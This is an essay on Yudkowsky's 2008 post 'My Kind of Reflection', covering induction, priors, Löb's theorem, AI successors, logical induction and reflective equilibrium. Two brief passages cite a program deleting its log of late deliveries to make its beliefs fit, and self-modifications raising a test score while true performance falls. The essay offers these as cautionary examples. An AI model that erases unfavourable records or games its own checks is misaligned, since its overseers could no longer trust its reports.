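# "My Kind of Reflection": Yudkowsky on using one's own reasoning to judge one's own reasoning

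## The regress of justification and the post's answer

*My Kind of Reflection* is a short essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He published it on the blog *Overcoming Bias* on 10 July 2008. In it he defends using one's rules of reasoning to judge those same rules, a practice that looks suspect at first.

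"My Kind of Reflection" is a sequel to *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, published two days earlier, in which Yudkowsky argued that nobody can avoid using their own reasoning to judge their own reasoning. A reader compared his view to that of the philosopher William Bartley, and Yudkowsky replied with a list of nine points that he thought distinguished his position. Both essays now appear in the part on values of *Rationality*, an edited collection of his posts from 2006 to 2009, but they are about reasoning. He extended the method to values only at the end of that July.

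### Why expect the sun to rise?

Most people would say they expect the sun to rise tomorrow because it has risen every day so far. That answer relies on induction, which means predicting that unobserved cases will resemble observed ones. Physics does not help much to justify induction, because the laws of gravitation and nuclear physics account for past sunrises, but someone can still ask why those laws should hold tomorrow. One could appeal to Occam's Razor, the rule of preferring the simplest theory that fits the facts, since a law that always holds is simpler than one that stops holding on a certain date. But the Razor also needs a defence, and the obvious one is that it has worked well so far, which is induction again.

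Every reason seems to need a further reason, without end. Philosophers call this the regress of justification. David Hume raised the problem of induction in the eighteenth century, and the general form of the regress goes back to the Greek sceptics. As the questions continue, they move from the object level, which concerns claims about the world such as "the sun will rise", to the meta level, which concerns claims about the rules that produce them, such as "induction is reliable".

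Traditionally, a chain of reasons can stop at an unjustified assumption, return to a claim already used and so form a circle, or go on forever. If science may rest on one unjustified assumption, a defender of religious faith can ask why faith may not do the same. Yudkowsky takes that complaint seriously as philosophy, though he dislikes the spirit in which people usually make it. A circle seems to let people use any claim to justify itself, and no finite mind could go through an infinite chain.

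### Probability does not remove the problem

Bayesian probability theory specifies exactly how a reasoner should revise probabilities as evidence comes in, but it needs a prior, the probabilities the reasoner starts with before seeing the evidence. Yudkowsky concedes that the rules of updating do not solve the problem of induction, and he uses an example with an urn to show why.

Someone draws nine balls from an urn without putting them back. Three are red and six are white. What is the chance that the tenth is red?

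Suppose first that the maker of the urn picked a number *p* at random between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and then made each ball red with probability *p*. For a given *p*, the chance of drawing those nine balls in the order in which they came is *p*³(1 − *p*)⁶. Values of *p* that made the draws more likely now deserve more weight, and the chance of red on the next draw is the average of *p* under those weights:

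∫*p*⁴(1 − *p*)⁶ d*p* ÷ ∫*p*³(1 − *p*)⁶ d*p* = (4! 6!/11!) ÷ (3! 6!/10!) = 4/11

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. In general, after *r* red balls in *m* draws, the chance of red next is (*r* + 1)/(*m* + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession.

If the urn instead began with ten red balls and ten white, eleven remain after nine are removed. Seven of those are red, so the answer is 7/11.

Both reasoners put the chance of red at one half before the first draw. After seeing the same nine balls, one put it at 36% and the other at 64%, and neither made a mistake in arithmetic. Yudkowsky had already described a third case in his 2007 post *Inductive Bias*, where a monkey fills the urn and each ball has a known one-quarter chance of being red. After three reds in a row, the chance of a fourth is still exactly one quarter, and this reasoner will learn nothing from any number of draws. In the discussion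 of *Priors as Mathematical Objects*, Yudkowsky wrote that updating guarantees "a certain kind of consistency, but not correctness".

A person might be certain that each sunrise depends on a slip of paper drawn from a barrel, and that the barrel holds a limited number of slips marked "Yes". That person would think every sunrise makes the next one less likely. Yudkowsky imagines minds that reason this way about everything, and that also think simpler theories are less likely to be true. Asked why they keep to a rule that always fails, they reply that it has never worked for them before, which is a joke but also a good answer by their own standard.

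Even the uniform prior, under which each sunrise makes the next more likely, gives less confidence than most people have about the sun. After *n* sunrises in a row, Laplace's rule gives only a one-half chance that the next *n* + 1 will all follow. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) recounts how the statistician Harold Jeffreys used this result to show that the analysis could not explain our confidence in general laws. Laplace himself saw that his rule did not fit cases where background knowledge favours such a law. The philosopher John Norton goes further and holds that no probabilities are justified by default, because the facts of the case have to warrant them. That is sensible advice for an urn, since one can try to find out who filled it, but applying it to induction as a whole restarts the regress, because we know any fact about how the world will go on behaving by induction.

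### Going on with the mind one has

Yudkowsky answers that inquiry never has to stop at an unquestionable assumption, but that it always proceeds with the mind one has. He proposes to treat "Should I trust Occam's Razor?" like any other hard question, by asking how well the razor has worked in practice, whether probability theory supports it, and whether the universe looks like a place where it would work.

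He asks the same questions about his own brain. Natural selection shaped it for life on the savanna, not for mathematics, which is a reason to doubt it. On the other hand, selection would quickly have removed creatures that expected the opposite of whatever they had experienced. He admits that these answers use induction and the Razor, and that he eventually goes in a loop when someone keeps asking him why.

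Yudkowsky refuses to exempt anything from examination, including induction. He may rely on induction as heavily as someone who calls it an assumption that cannot be justified and must be accepted without further examination. But he goes on examining it "with the full force of my present intelligence", even though that intelligence rests on induction. The difference would matter if the future ceased to resemble the past even at its simplest and most stable level. Yudkowsky says that if he somehow survived this, he would have to start questioning induction.

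Yudkowsky illustrates this with the loss of religious faith. People who give up a religion use the brain they had as believers to notice that prayers go unanswered, or that the story of creation makes little sense even on its own premises. They do not have to empty their minds first. He thinks a faith is dangerous because it may discourage people from applying their ordinary reasoning abilities to the faith itself.

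Yudkowsky would like to see a justification that starts from nothing at all, but he does not expect to. A listener who does not already infer "B" from "if A then B" and "A" cannot follow any argument, and no argument will persuade a rock. This seems right, and it removes one complaint, because if no rule of reasoning can be justified to an empty mind, then failing that test does not count against induction in particular. It does much less to show which minds are good ones to start with, since the people with the barrel of slips also keep reasoning with the minds they have.

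### A program that inspects itself

The first of the nine points in *My Kind of Reflection* traces this attitude to Yudkowsky's attempts to work out how to build a self-modifying agent, a program that can rewrite its own code, including the part that reasons. When he writes about using induction to license induction, he is thinking of such a program considering a change to the part of itself that performs induction. He argues that anyone who would not want the program to remove that part should not hold a philosophy that calls induction unjustifiable.

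A hypothetical program uses an induction module to predict whether deliveries will arrive on time. According to a log, the module got 900 of its last 1,000 predictions right. The program is evaluating whether to delete the module. Without it, the program would answer at random and be right about half the time.

To compare the two versions, the program has to forecast how each would do. Applied to the module's record, Laplace's rule gives each future prediction a probability of 901/1,002, or about 0.90, of being correct. Over the next thousand deliveries, the program can therefore expect about 899 correct answers with the module and 500 without, so it keeps the module. If the log had shown 400 correct answers, the same calculation would have favoured deleting the module.

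The program uses induction when it makes a forecast from the log. Suppose a cautious engineer wants a neutral verdict and bars the program from using induction at this step, because induction is the thing under review. The log then has no bearing on the next thousand deliveries, so the program has no basis for preferring either version.

A program with the opposite habit, which predicts that every record will reverse, could run the same review. With a log of 100 correct answers in 1,000, it would forecast its own accuracy as 1 − 101/1,002, which is again 901/1,002, and it too would keep its rule. An outside observer can easily see which program does better, but both reviews end in approval, so approval alone cannot make a rule trustworthy. Yudkowsky accepts this and holds that such consistency is only a side effect of trying to succeed.

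Yudkowsky's second point is that the program should treat its own transistors just as it would treat transistors anywhere else. It can then read the log of its own module as it would read a thermometer's record, without any special procedure. In particular, he suspects that a well-built AI would not have to try to avoid using Occam's Razor while considering changes to its version of the Razor.

### The witness who vouches for himself

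Yudkowsky also borrows a rule from the physicist E. T. Jaynes. In *Probability Theory*, Jaynes (2003) lists the properties he wants an imaginary robot's reasoning to have, including that the robot "always takes into account all of the evidence it has" that is relevant to a question. Yudkowsky adds "computing power permitting" and concludes that someone who thinks induction works should use it on every question, including questions about induction.

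This stretches the original somewhat. Jaynes was writing about evidence, and he put the rule among the conditions for how the robot deals with the outer world, whereas induction is a way of handling evidence. The point about transistors partly supports the extension, because a program that regards its own module as one more object in the world must count the module's record as evidence to follow Jaynes's rule. But the program needs a further rule to treat that record as a guide to the future, and Jaynes's condition does not supply one.

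An obvious objection is that we can't use induction to judge whether induction is reliable, just as a court can't settle whether a witness is lying by asking him if he is honest. On this view, although Jaynes wanted to include all the evidence, we should leave out whatever induction itself leads us to conclude about induction.

Yudkowsky replies that we have nothing else to judge our reasoning with. Someone who rejects his own reasoning has no means left to evaluate it, and if he defers to a computer program instead, he is still the one deciding to trust the program. *Fundamental Doubts*, published two days after the list of nine points, applies this argument to the whole brain, saying that nobody can begin by distrusting everything that neurons produce.

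Yudkowsky's reply establishes less than it may seem to. It shows that refusing to use a rule when judging that rule brings us no closer to knowing whether it is reliable, but it does not show that the rule is reliable. Most rules can also be checked against other beliefs. One reader, commenting on *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, suggested testing beliefs one or a few at a time against all the others, as evolution changes a few genes at a time, so that the other beliefs provide partly independent evidence. The commenter granted that a mistaken background can lock in a mistaken belief. The method fails almost entirely for induction, because very little of the background is independent of it, which leaves only Yudkowsky's reply to support its use.

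### What the inspection is for

Yudkowsky separates two reasons for examining one's foundations. A person may do it defensively, imagining a sceptical philosopher and wanting to appear fair. Or he may want to get as close to the truth as he can, and think that Occam's Razor might be wrong or that he might be applying it badly. Only the second reason interests Yudkowsky, who has little patience with "mere dutiful doubts". The self-approving programs also trouble him less than they would trouble a sceptic, because he wants to reason better, starting from the reasoning he already has, rather than find a proof that would convince any possible mind.

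Inspecting our reasoning in this way should change it. Yudkowsky's example is lightning. Maxwell's equations, the laws of electricity and magnetism, are a simpler explanation than an angry Thor, although few people ever master them and Thor feels simpler to the human brain. They are simpler in the sense used in information theory, where one measure of simplicity is the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the thing described. The equations need a few lines of code, while a program that included Thor would have to specify a mind capable of anger. People began with a rough preference for simplicity, used it to learn about the world, and then corrected their idea of simplicity.

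The reader who proposed testing beliefs a few at a time wanted each of the several mathematical versions of the Razor tried out on real tasks, because the everyday success of the informal rule does not show that any of them is right. Yudkowsky could accept that without changing his position, since his own first question about the Razor was how well a particular version works in practice.

The last of these points limits the changes, since improved foundations should "add up to normality". After any amount of reflection, 2 + 2 should still equal 4, not "fish". Anyone who reaches a different answer, or who concludes that the universe is not regular after all, should suspect their reasoning, although Yudkowsky leaves open the question of why the universe is regular. The lightning example fits this well enough, because Maxwell's equations replaced the explanation and left the storms as they were.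 But people once felt quite sure that Thor was a simple explanation, and they had to give up that conviction. Yudkowsky gives no rule for telling in advance which convictions should survive reflection and which are merely familiar.

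## When a loop of justification is not a circular argument

Yudkowsky's ninth point answers the objection that all of this is circular. He holds that a loop of justifications passing through the meta level differs from circular logic, a term he uses for loops that stay within the object level. He forbids loops of that kind. He admits that he has not yet formalized the difference and that his theory of reflection is unfinished, so readers have to judge the claim by looking at particular cases.

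### Whether induction works, and why

Yudkowsky allows a reasoner to use induction to answer "Does induction work?" but not "Why does induction work?" Answering the first question means making a forecast, as a program does when it assigns a probability to its next prediction, and the program's past record is evidence for that forecast. Answering the second means explaining why the universe is regular. "Because induction works" only repeats the fact that needs explaining. "Because I believe it works" makes the regularity of the universe depend on an opinion, which Yudkowsky calls magical thinking. Similarly, a century of traffic is good evidence that a bridge will hold tomorrow, but it does not explain why the bridge holds.

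One reader objected that many applications of induction do not work very well. Yudkowsky replied that the fundamental laws appear to be perfectly stable, but the everyday patterns that rest on them sometimes break, which is why everyday induction works imperfectly. This answers a "why" question, but only by assuming that the laws are stable.

### The helium atom and the Bible

*Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* gives the example of a sheet of paper with two sentences on it. One says that everything on the sheet is true, and the other says that a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams. (The real figure is about 7 × 10⁻²⁴ grams.) If the sheet could justify its own claims, people could learn the masses of atoms without observing anything. Yudkowsky compares this to breaking the second law of thermodynamics, since it would create information from nothing. Even people who already believed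 the sheet would have no idea why its number should match the atom's mass, and a sheet that gave 30 grams would have just as much support.

A believer who says that the Bible is the word of God because the Bible says so seems to be making the same mistake, but Yudkowsky does not object to the loop itself. If the Bible had contained the periodic table centuries before chemistry, and had been right about everything else that people could check, he would take its statement about its own origin seriously, though he would not be certain, since aliens might have written it. He objects that the Bible contains errors, and that any error that casts doubt on the book also casts doubt on its claim to be reliable. He gives a similar reply to believers who say that God placed their faith in them, a claim he thinks would deserve attention if people could find the hundredth digit of pi by faith.

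These cases suggest that a belief needs a credible causal account of how it came to match the world. The account must describe a process that would have produced a different belief if the world had been different. A chemist can give one for helium, because the weight of a known quantity of gas depends on the mass of its atoms, but whoever wrote the sheet would have written "20 grams" whatever helium weighed.

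The criterion handles easy cases well, but people have to apply it with the minds they already have, and they can disagree about which accounts are credible. The AI researcher Abram Demski, commenting on Gordon Worley's *The Problem of the Criterion* (2021), agreed with Yudkowsky's answer to the regress. But he doubted that most readers of Yudkowsky's essay can tell bad circles from acceptable ones after reading it, because it mainly defends particular cases. Yudkowsky relies on common sense here. He expects that anyone determined to use a circular argument will call it a "reflective loop", even if it consists of a scrap of paper with "Trust me" written on it.

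### Premises and rules

A reader of the nine points suggested a more exact distinction, which philosophers already used. An argument is premise-circular if its conclusion is one of its premises, as on the helium sheet. It is rule-circular if it concludes that a rule is reliable and uses that rule in one of its steps. "Induction has worked in the past, so it will go on working" is rule-circular, because only induction leads from its premise about the past to its conclusion about the future.

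The distinction matters because a rule-circular argument can fail to reach its conclusion, while a premise-circular argument assumes its conclusion from the start. For example, a program that uses induction to review its induction module will delete the module if the module's record is bad enough.

Yudkowsky replied that Occam's Razor, like many kinds of induction, could be described as a premise instead of a rule by treating it as a Bayesian prior. He is right that the choice between these descriptions is partly a matter of convention. The rule "add one to the successes and two to the trials" gives the same forecasts as the premise "every value of *p* is equally likely." Another reader objected that a prior is a set of probabilities, whereas the Razor tells people how to choose a prior.

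Still, the reply does not make induction equivalent to the helium sheet. A reasoner who starts with the uniform prior has not assumed that the future will resemble the past in any particular respect, and would conclude from a long run of failures that a method is bad. But the reply does mean that the distinction between "premise" and "rule" cannot fully explain the difference between good loops and bad ones.

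An argument can avoid premise-circularity and still be worthless, because rule-circular arguments can also support bad rules. Gerhard Schurz, an Austrian philosopher of science, gives an example in *Meta-Induction* (2020), a set of lecture slides on the problem of induction. He considers the rule "if the authority says something, infer that it is true". The authority says that this rule is reliable, so by the rule it is reliable. Schurz objects that anyone can defend an opposing authority in the same way. The Bible's assurance about itself closely fits this pattern.

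### The rule that has never worked

An inductor expects past patterns to continue, while a counter-inductor, like the program that kept its rule despite a log full of errors, expects them to reverse. If the inductor has been right 10 times out of 10, Laplace's rule gives its next prediction a (10 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 11/12 chance of being right. If the counter-inductor has been wrong 10 times out of 10, the rule gives its next prediction a 1/12 chance of being right, which the counter-inductor reverses to 11/12.

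The inductor and the counter-inductor are each about 92% confident in their next prediction. If the counter-inductor fails another thousand times, its confidence rises to 1,011/1,012. A single success would lower its confidence from 11/12 to 11/13, as a single failure would for the inductor. The counter-inductor is therefore examining itself honestly by its own standard, and its argument is not premise-circular. The same is true of the inductor, so neither premise-circularity nor self-approval distinguishes the two.

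Yudkowsky raises this problem himself, asking whether most randomly generated minds would be wrong even after they became self-consistent. He answers that human minds did not arise at random, relying on his point that natural selection would have removed creatures like the counter-inductor. This gives the kind of causal account that the sheet of paper lacked. Animals that learned where the predators were tended to live longer than those that drew the opposite lesson.

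This appeal is itself inductive, because biologists infer natural selection from fossils and living species by assuming that nature worked in the past much as it does now. Even if we grant the history, it shows only that induction worked for our ancestors, and a counter-inductor could accept all of it and conclude that induction is about to fail. Yudkowsky partly concedes this when he says that he can see how his brain might have evolved to observe the universe accurately "if my observations are correct". The appeal gives the counter-inductor no reason to change, but it has some value for people who already use induction, because they might have found reasons in biology to distrust their brains, and in some respects they have.

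### Schurz's defence of induction

In a 2024 talk at UC Irvine, *The Optimality of Meta-Induction*, Schurz concedes Hume's point that no non-circular argument can show that induction is reliable. He instead offers what he claims is a non-circular argument that a certain kind of induction is optimal, meaning that no available method of prediction does better in the long run. Sterkenburg explains in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction* that this argument refines the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's defense of induction as the best bet available, and that it uses results from a branch of machine learning called prediction with expert advice.

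Schurz distinguishes object-induction, which predicts events from past events, from meta-induction, which uses the success rates of competing prediction methods. *A Meta-Inductive Approach to Hume's Problem of Induction* quotes his description of the simplest meta-inductivist, who copies whichever method has done best so far. This strategy fails if, for example, one method always predicts rain, another always predicts sun, and the weather is always the opposite of what the leading method predicts. Someone who copies the leader will then be wrong every day, although one of the two methods must be right at least half the time.

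A better strategy blends the predictions and gives more weight to methods with better records. Suppose there are *N* methods and *T* predictions, each a number between 0 and 1, and the error is the distance from the outcome. With one standard choice of weights, the average error of the blend exceeds that of the best method by at most

√(ln *N* ÷ 2*T*)

With two methods, that is about 0.19 after 10 predictions and 0.02 after 1,000. The proof is purely mathematical and makes no assumptions about the future, so the result holds even if outcomes are chosen to defeat the forecaster. If the two methods are the inductor and the counter-inductor, the blend will give more weight to the inductor as long as it keeps predicting better. If the counter-inductor started to predict better consistently, the weight would shift towards it.

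This improves on the appeal to natural selection, because a counter-inductor who accepts mathematical proofs has to accept this one. But the theorem only compares methods with one another, so if every available method is poor, the blend may be poor too. Schurz also needs a further step to justify ordinary induction. He argues that object-induction has the better track record so far, and that meta-induction therefore supports using it. Henderson examined this step in *Crossing Levels* (2023) and found no convincing argument for it. Tom Sterkenburg objected that meta-induction can at most justify predictions for the present and the near future, not general laws. Schurz addressed that objection in *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations* (2024). The objection is serious, because people expect the laws of physics to hold for a very long time, and a strategy that is always ready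 to switch methods gives little support for that expectation.

### Löb's theorem

A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's post asked, "Can I prove that induction works?", and suggested that the answer might be no even if induction does work. Mathematical logic has an exact result of this kind about proof, called Löb's theorem. It says that, for any statement *C*, if a formal system strong enough for basic arithmetic can prove "if *C* is provable, then *C* is true", then it can already prove *C*. Here "provable" means provable in that same system.

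The proof uses a sentence *L*, defined as "if *L* is provable, then *C* is true". Suppose that *L* is provable. Then the system can prove both *L* and that *L* is provable, so it can prove *C*. By the starting assumption, if *C* is provable, then *C* is true. So if *L* is provable, *C* is true. This is *L* itself, so the system has proved *L*. It can therefore prove that *L* is provable, and *C* follows.

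Now let *C* be "2 = 1". A consistent system cannot prove that 2 = 1, so by Löb's theorem it cannot prove "if it is provable that 2 = 1, then 2 = 1" either. To endorse all its own proofs, a system would have to prove such a conditional for every statement, and it would then prove every statement, including the false ones. The helium sheet has the same problem, but here one can show precisely what goes wrong. Yudkowsky had already noted in *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem*, from August 2008, that the result might be an issue for self-modifying AIs. In *You Provably Can't Trust Yourself*, published on 19 August, he argued that people should trust a thought because a trustworthy rule produced it, not because they think it.

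A stronger system can include, without contradiction, an axiom that everything a weaker system proves is true. But as a reader of *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* observed, this axiom does not cover the stronger system's own proofs.

This is a problem for an agent that acts only when it can prove the action safe. Suppose the agent wants to build a successor that follows the same policy and is better at finding proofs. It cannot check the successor's decisions one by one in advance, because an agent that could predict a smarter successor in detail would already be as smart, as MIRI explained when announcing *Vingean Reflection* (2015). It therefore needs a general guarantee that whatever the successor proves is true. If the successor uses the same formal system, Löb's theorem rules this out. The agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker system, but the successor then faces the same restriction,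 and each generation can prove less than the one before. Yudkowsky and the mathematician Marcello Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle in 2013.

The obstacle is awkward for Yudkowsky's view, since he wanted a program that could examine its own reasoning and keep it. But it applies to agents that require proof, and MIRI thought real agents were unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs. The program that kept its induction module needed only a forecast that the module would do better than guessing.

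### What probability recovered

In 2013, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász made the first attempt to get around the obstacle with probabilities. Alfred Tarski had proved in the 1930s that no sufficiently expressive language can define truth for its own sentences. They showed that such a language can still contain a function that gives the probabilities of its own sentences, as MIRI reported in *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013). If the system assigns a sentence a probability strictly between *a* and *b*, it assigns probability 1 to the statement that this probability lies between *a* and *b*.

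Yudkowsky illustrated the result in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* with the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%". The sentence is true if a reasoner gives it 29% and false if the reasoner gives it 30%. The solution is to let reasoners know their own probabilities to within any margin of error, however small, but not exactly. Such a reasoner gives the sentence almost exactly 30%, and thinks there is about a 30% chance that its own figure is slightly below 30% and a 70% chance that it is slightly above. The loss of precision seems small. However, the proof showed only that suitable probabilities exist, not how to compute them, and Yudkowsky said that the Löbian obstacle remained unresolved.

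*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, and improves those probabilities over time. The paper treats each probability as the price of a share that pays one dollar if the statement is true. The prices count as good if no trader who uses an efficient strategy and risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profits from them.

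Reasoners of this kind come to trust their future beliefs, according to the self-trust theorem in *Logical Induction*. Even if a reasoner now thinks a statement is unlikely, it will assign the statement a probability of at least 95% given that its own future probability for it will be above 95%. The theorem also applies to the sentence "my future probability for this sentence will be below one half". Given that the future probability will be exactly one half, the reasoner correctly answers that the sentence is false. Given only that the future probability will be extremely close to one half, it answers roughly one half.

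This is close to what Yudkowsky wanted in 2008, because the reasoner uses its present methods to judge its future ones without contradicting itself. But Garrabrant and colleagues describe the algorithm as impractical. Its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that takes, and it does not make decisions. The theorem is also about the reasoner's own later beliefs, whereas an agent choosing a successor must decide whether to let a different program act.

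### Approving a successor

In his comments on Worley's essay, Demski said that accepting probabilities in place of certainty largely solves the problem of self-trust, but his later work shows how much remained to be done. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) define an agent as trusting a later version of itself if it does not prefer to modify that version when it has the chance. They prove that, under certain assumptions, an agent that follows updateless decision theory never strictly prefers to modify itself. Following this theory roughly means choosing the action one would have wanted to commit to beforehand.

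The assumptions are strong. Each modification may change the agent's response to only one situation. The agent must also estimate the value of its future choice at least as highly as if it had already found the best option. The authors compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They call their results sketches and say that logical induction does not yet support a suitable version of the theory. So probability removes the contradiction that Löb's theorem exposed, but an agent still needs a good reason to expect its later choices to be good.

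In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) study the test that a proposed change has to pass. They prove that if the proposed programs are unrestricted, no procedure that always finishes can accept every genuine improvement and reject everything else, even if it makes random choices. If the test covers only limited running time and a limited number of proposals, guarantees become possible, but only for the score on that test. Each accepted change in a series can raise the score while lowering true performance. The program that kept its module because of a log of deliveries faces the same risk, since its log was also a limited test.

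Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, describes programs that may rewrite their own interpreter, the part that carries out their instructions, if each change comes with a proof that a small checker accepts. In one example, the checker accepts a change that gives meaning to applying a number as if it were a function, because ordinary sums still give the same results. It rejects a change that would double every numerical result. A program may also revise the conditions for accepting changes, but the revision must pass a check one level up. This comes close to Yudkowsky's picture of a mind that improves its rules by using them. But Amin's design leaves the small checker as the one part that everyone has to trust, while Yudkowsky would want the program to be able to examine that part too.

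## Neurath's boat, reflective equilibrium and pancritical rationalism

Yudkowsky's refusal to exempt any part of a mind from examination has precedents in twentieth-century philosophy. *My Kind of Reflection* names only one, William Bartley's pancritical rationalism, and leaves open whether other philosophers share the nine features on Yudkowsky's list. Readers compared his view with Otto Neurath's image of a ship at sea and with the method of reflective equilibrium.

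### Rebuilding the ship at sea

Neurath was an Austrian philosopher and social scientist in the Vienna Circle, a group that wanted to state all of science in one common language. Some of its members hoped to build science on protocol sentences, which report what a named person observed at a given time. Rudolf Carnap held that these reports need no checking. Neurath disagreed in *Protocol Sentences* (1932), where he compared scientists to sailors who have to rebuild their ship on the open sea and can never take it apart in dry dock and start again with the best materials.

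Neurath imagines a scholar called Kalon who can write with both hands at once. Kalon's left hand records that he saw nothing in the room except a table, while his right hand records that he saw nothing except a bird. Both are first-hand reports of the same moment, but science cannot keep both. When a new sentence conflicts with the accepted system, scientists can drop the sentence or change the system to fit it. For Neurath, any sentence can be dropped, including his own reports, and he may well discard one of them and adopt one of Kalon's instead.

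The American philosopher W. V. Quine adopted the image and used it often. In his essay "Natural Kinds" (1969), he argued that natural selection helps to explain why our inductive habits tend to succeed. The objection that this uses induction to defend induction did not trouble him, because he thought philosophy had no position outside science. Yudkowsky gave almost the same argument nearly forty years later.

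Yudkowsky's view also closely resembles Neurath's. Neurath's sailors have no dry dock in which to rebuild their boat, just as Yudkowsky says no argument can start from an empty mind, and both men allow any belief to be replaced in its turn. Neurath treats his own reports like anyone else's, much as Yudkowsky advises that a program should regard its own transistors as it would any others.

Zovko and Renić (2024), in *Neurath's Ship Metaphor*, object that shipbuilders can replace planks only in dock. This takes the metaphor rather literally, but some parts of a mind do seem hard to remove while the mind is using them, such as the induction module that a program needs to review itself. Yudkowsky's answer is to keep the old part in place until a better one is ready.

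Neurath says much less about how the sailors could tell whether they had improved the ship. He imagines a sorting machine whose gears are the accepted laws and reports. A bell rings when someone feeds in a sentence that contradicts them, and people must then replace the sentence or rebuild the machine. But the bell responds only to contradictions, so a machine built from a consistent fantasy would stay silent as long as people fed it sentences that fit the fantasy. New observations might ring the bell, but people would be free to discard them.

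### Rules and cases that correct each other

Reflective equilibrium is agreement between general principles and particular judgments, which people reach by revising each in the light of the other. The idea comes from the American philosopher Nelson Goodman, who used it to answer Hume. The philosopher Stephen Stich and the psychologist Richard Nisbett describe his answer, before attacking it, in *Justification and the Psychology of Human Reasoning* (1980). Goodman said that nobody can guarantee a prediction will come true, so justifying induction must mean something other than giving that guarantee. On his account, we give up a rule if it leads to inferences we are unwilling to accept, and we give up an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to amend. Goodman admitted that this "looks flagrantly circular", but he called the circle a virtuous one and held that rules and inferences need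 no justification beyond this agreement.

The political philosopher John Rawls named the method reflective equilibrium and applied it to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). This made it a forerunner of Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition, which is what a person would want if they knew more, thought more and understood themselves better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, Rawls starts from considered judgments, which people make when they are well informed and calm and have nothing to gain from the answer.

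In *Methodology*, DeGrazia and Millum give an example from medical ethics, where a patient's consent counts only if it is voluntary. We might begin with the principle that people act involuntarily if someone or something external causes them to act. But a person who agrees to tutor someone for a reasonable hourly rate is responding to an external cause, the money, and almost everyone would call that voluntary. We could revise the principle by adding "unless they want a tutoring job", but that would tell us almost nothing about other cases. DeGrazia and Millum prefer to say that people act involuntarily if the external cause is one they do not endorse, because we can try this version on new cases.

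The amended principle can then lead someone to revise a judgment. Suppose a nurse has always thought that a smoker who quits because a doctor frightened her did not quit voluntarily. If the smoker is glad of the warning, the amended principle implies that she quit voluntarily, and the nurse may decide that the old judgment was hasty.

In narrow reflective equilibrium, people fit principles to their initial judgments and make only minor corrections. In wide reflective equilibrium, they also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against each, and background theories from fields such as psychology and economics. Any of their judgments may change, and Rawls doubted that anyone could complete the process. A second encyclopedia article titled *Reflective Equilibrium* equates Goodman's method with the narrow kind. Yudkowsky's approach is closer to the wide kind, since he thinks learning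 physics should change our idea of what counts as a simple explanation.

Wide equilibrium brings back the worry about circularity, because a background theory adds no support to a principle if both rest on the same judgments. The philosopher Norman Daniels therefore required background theories to draw on different judgments. Knight, in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, defends this requirement because it stops people from counting a judgment twice. The reader who wanted to test beliefs a few at a time against all the others had a similar idea, and Daniels's requirement runs into the same difficulty as that idea when the principle is induction.

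### Consistency as a side effect

The aim of reflective equilibrium is agreement, and for Goodman agreement is also the justification. Yudkowsky rejects both ideas. A mind is reflectively consistent if it would not change its own rules and aims after examining them. Yudkowsky says that nobody should pursue this consistency for its own sake, and that it is "not a special warrant of trustworthiness".

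He illustrates this with maps. Five accurate maps of a city will agree with each other because each matches the city, but a map drawn from imagination and four copies of it will also agree. A traveller can't tell which set she has by comparing the maps, but she can find out by walking down a few streets.

Yudkowsky expects a good self-modifying agent to become consistent in the way that accurate maps do. The program that reviewed its induction module kept the version it expected to predict deliveries better. If it keeps making such comparisons, it may eventually run out of changes it expects to help. It will then be reflectively consistent, even though it was only trying to predict deliveries.

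We judge success with our current minds too, as Yudkowsky grants when he says that the program relies on "its current mind's anticipation of the consequences". The counter-inductor also expects to succeed. Aiming at success therefore doesn't guarantee that a mind is reasoning well, but it does affect what the mind does next. Someone who only wants two maps to agree can erase a street from one of them. Similarly, a program designed only to make its beliefs fit together could delete its log of late deliveries. Neither step would help anyone find an address or forecast a delivery.

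Some defenders of reflective equilibrium share Yudkowsky's concern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Catherine Elgin's warning that beliefs may support each other only through "a judicious disregard for contravening considerations". Elgin wants the commitments people start with to carry some weight of their own, so that agreement among beliefs is never enough by itself. Her view therefore differs less sharply from Yudkowsky's than Goodman's does.

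Yudkowsky may also undervalue consistency. One reader of the post replied that testing a theory against reality can be slow, expensive or dangerous, so it makes sense to check the theory for contradictions first. If a map shows a staircase that always goes up and still returns to its starting point, we know the map is wrong without visiting the city. The essay *Circular Reasoning* supports this with a rule of probability. If finding a contradiction should make us less confident in a set of beliefs, then looking for one and finding none should make us somewhat more confident.

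For example, suppose that half of all maps are accurate and half are fantasies, and that 40% of the fantasies contain an impossible staircase. The probability that a map without such a staircase is accurate is

0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.625

The check raised our confidence from 50% to 62.5%. Checking four copies of the same map would not raise it any further, because the copies would pass whenever the original did. Yudkowsky could accept this, since he denies only that consistency is a special warrant.

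### Bad rules in equilibrium

Stich and Nisbett used psychology against Goodman. They argued that if agreement between rules and accepted inferences is enough to justify a rule, then a bad rule is justified for anyone who both follows and endorses it. Their first example is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that an outcome in a fair game becomes more likely the longer it fails to appear. Many gamblers reason this way, and Henry Coppée, a philosophy professor, endorsed the reasoning in a nineteenth-century logic textbook. He wrote that if one face of a die has not come up in very many throws, its chances grow "until they approach very near to certainty".

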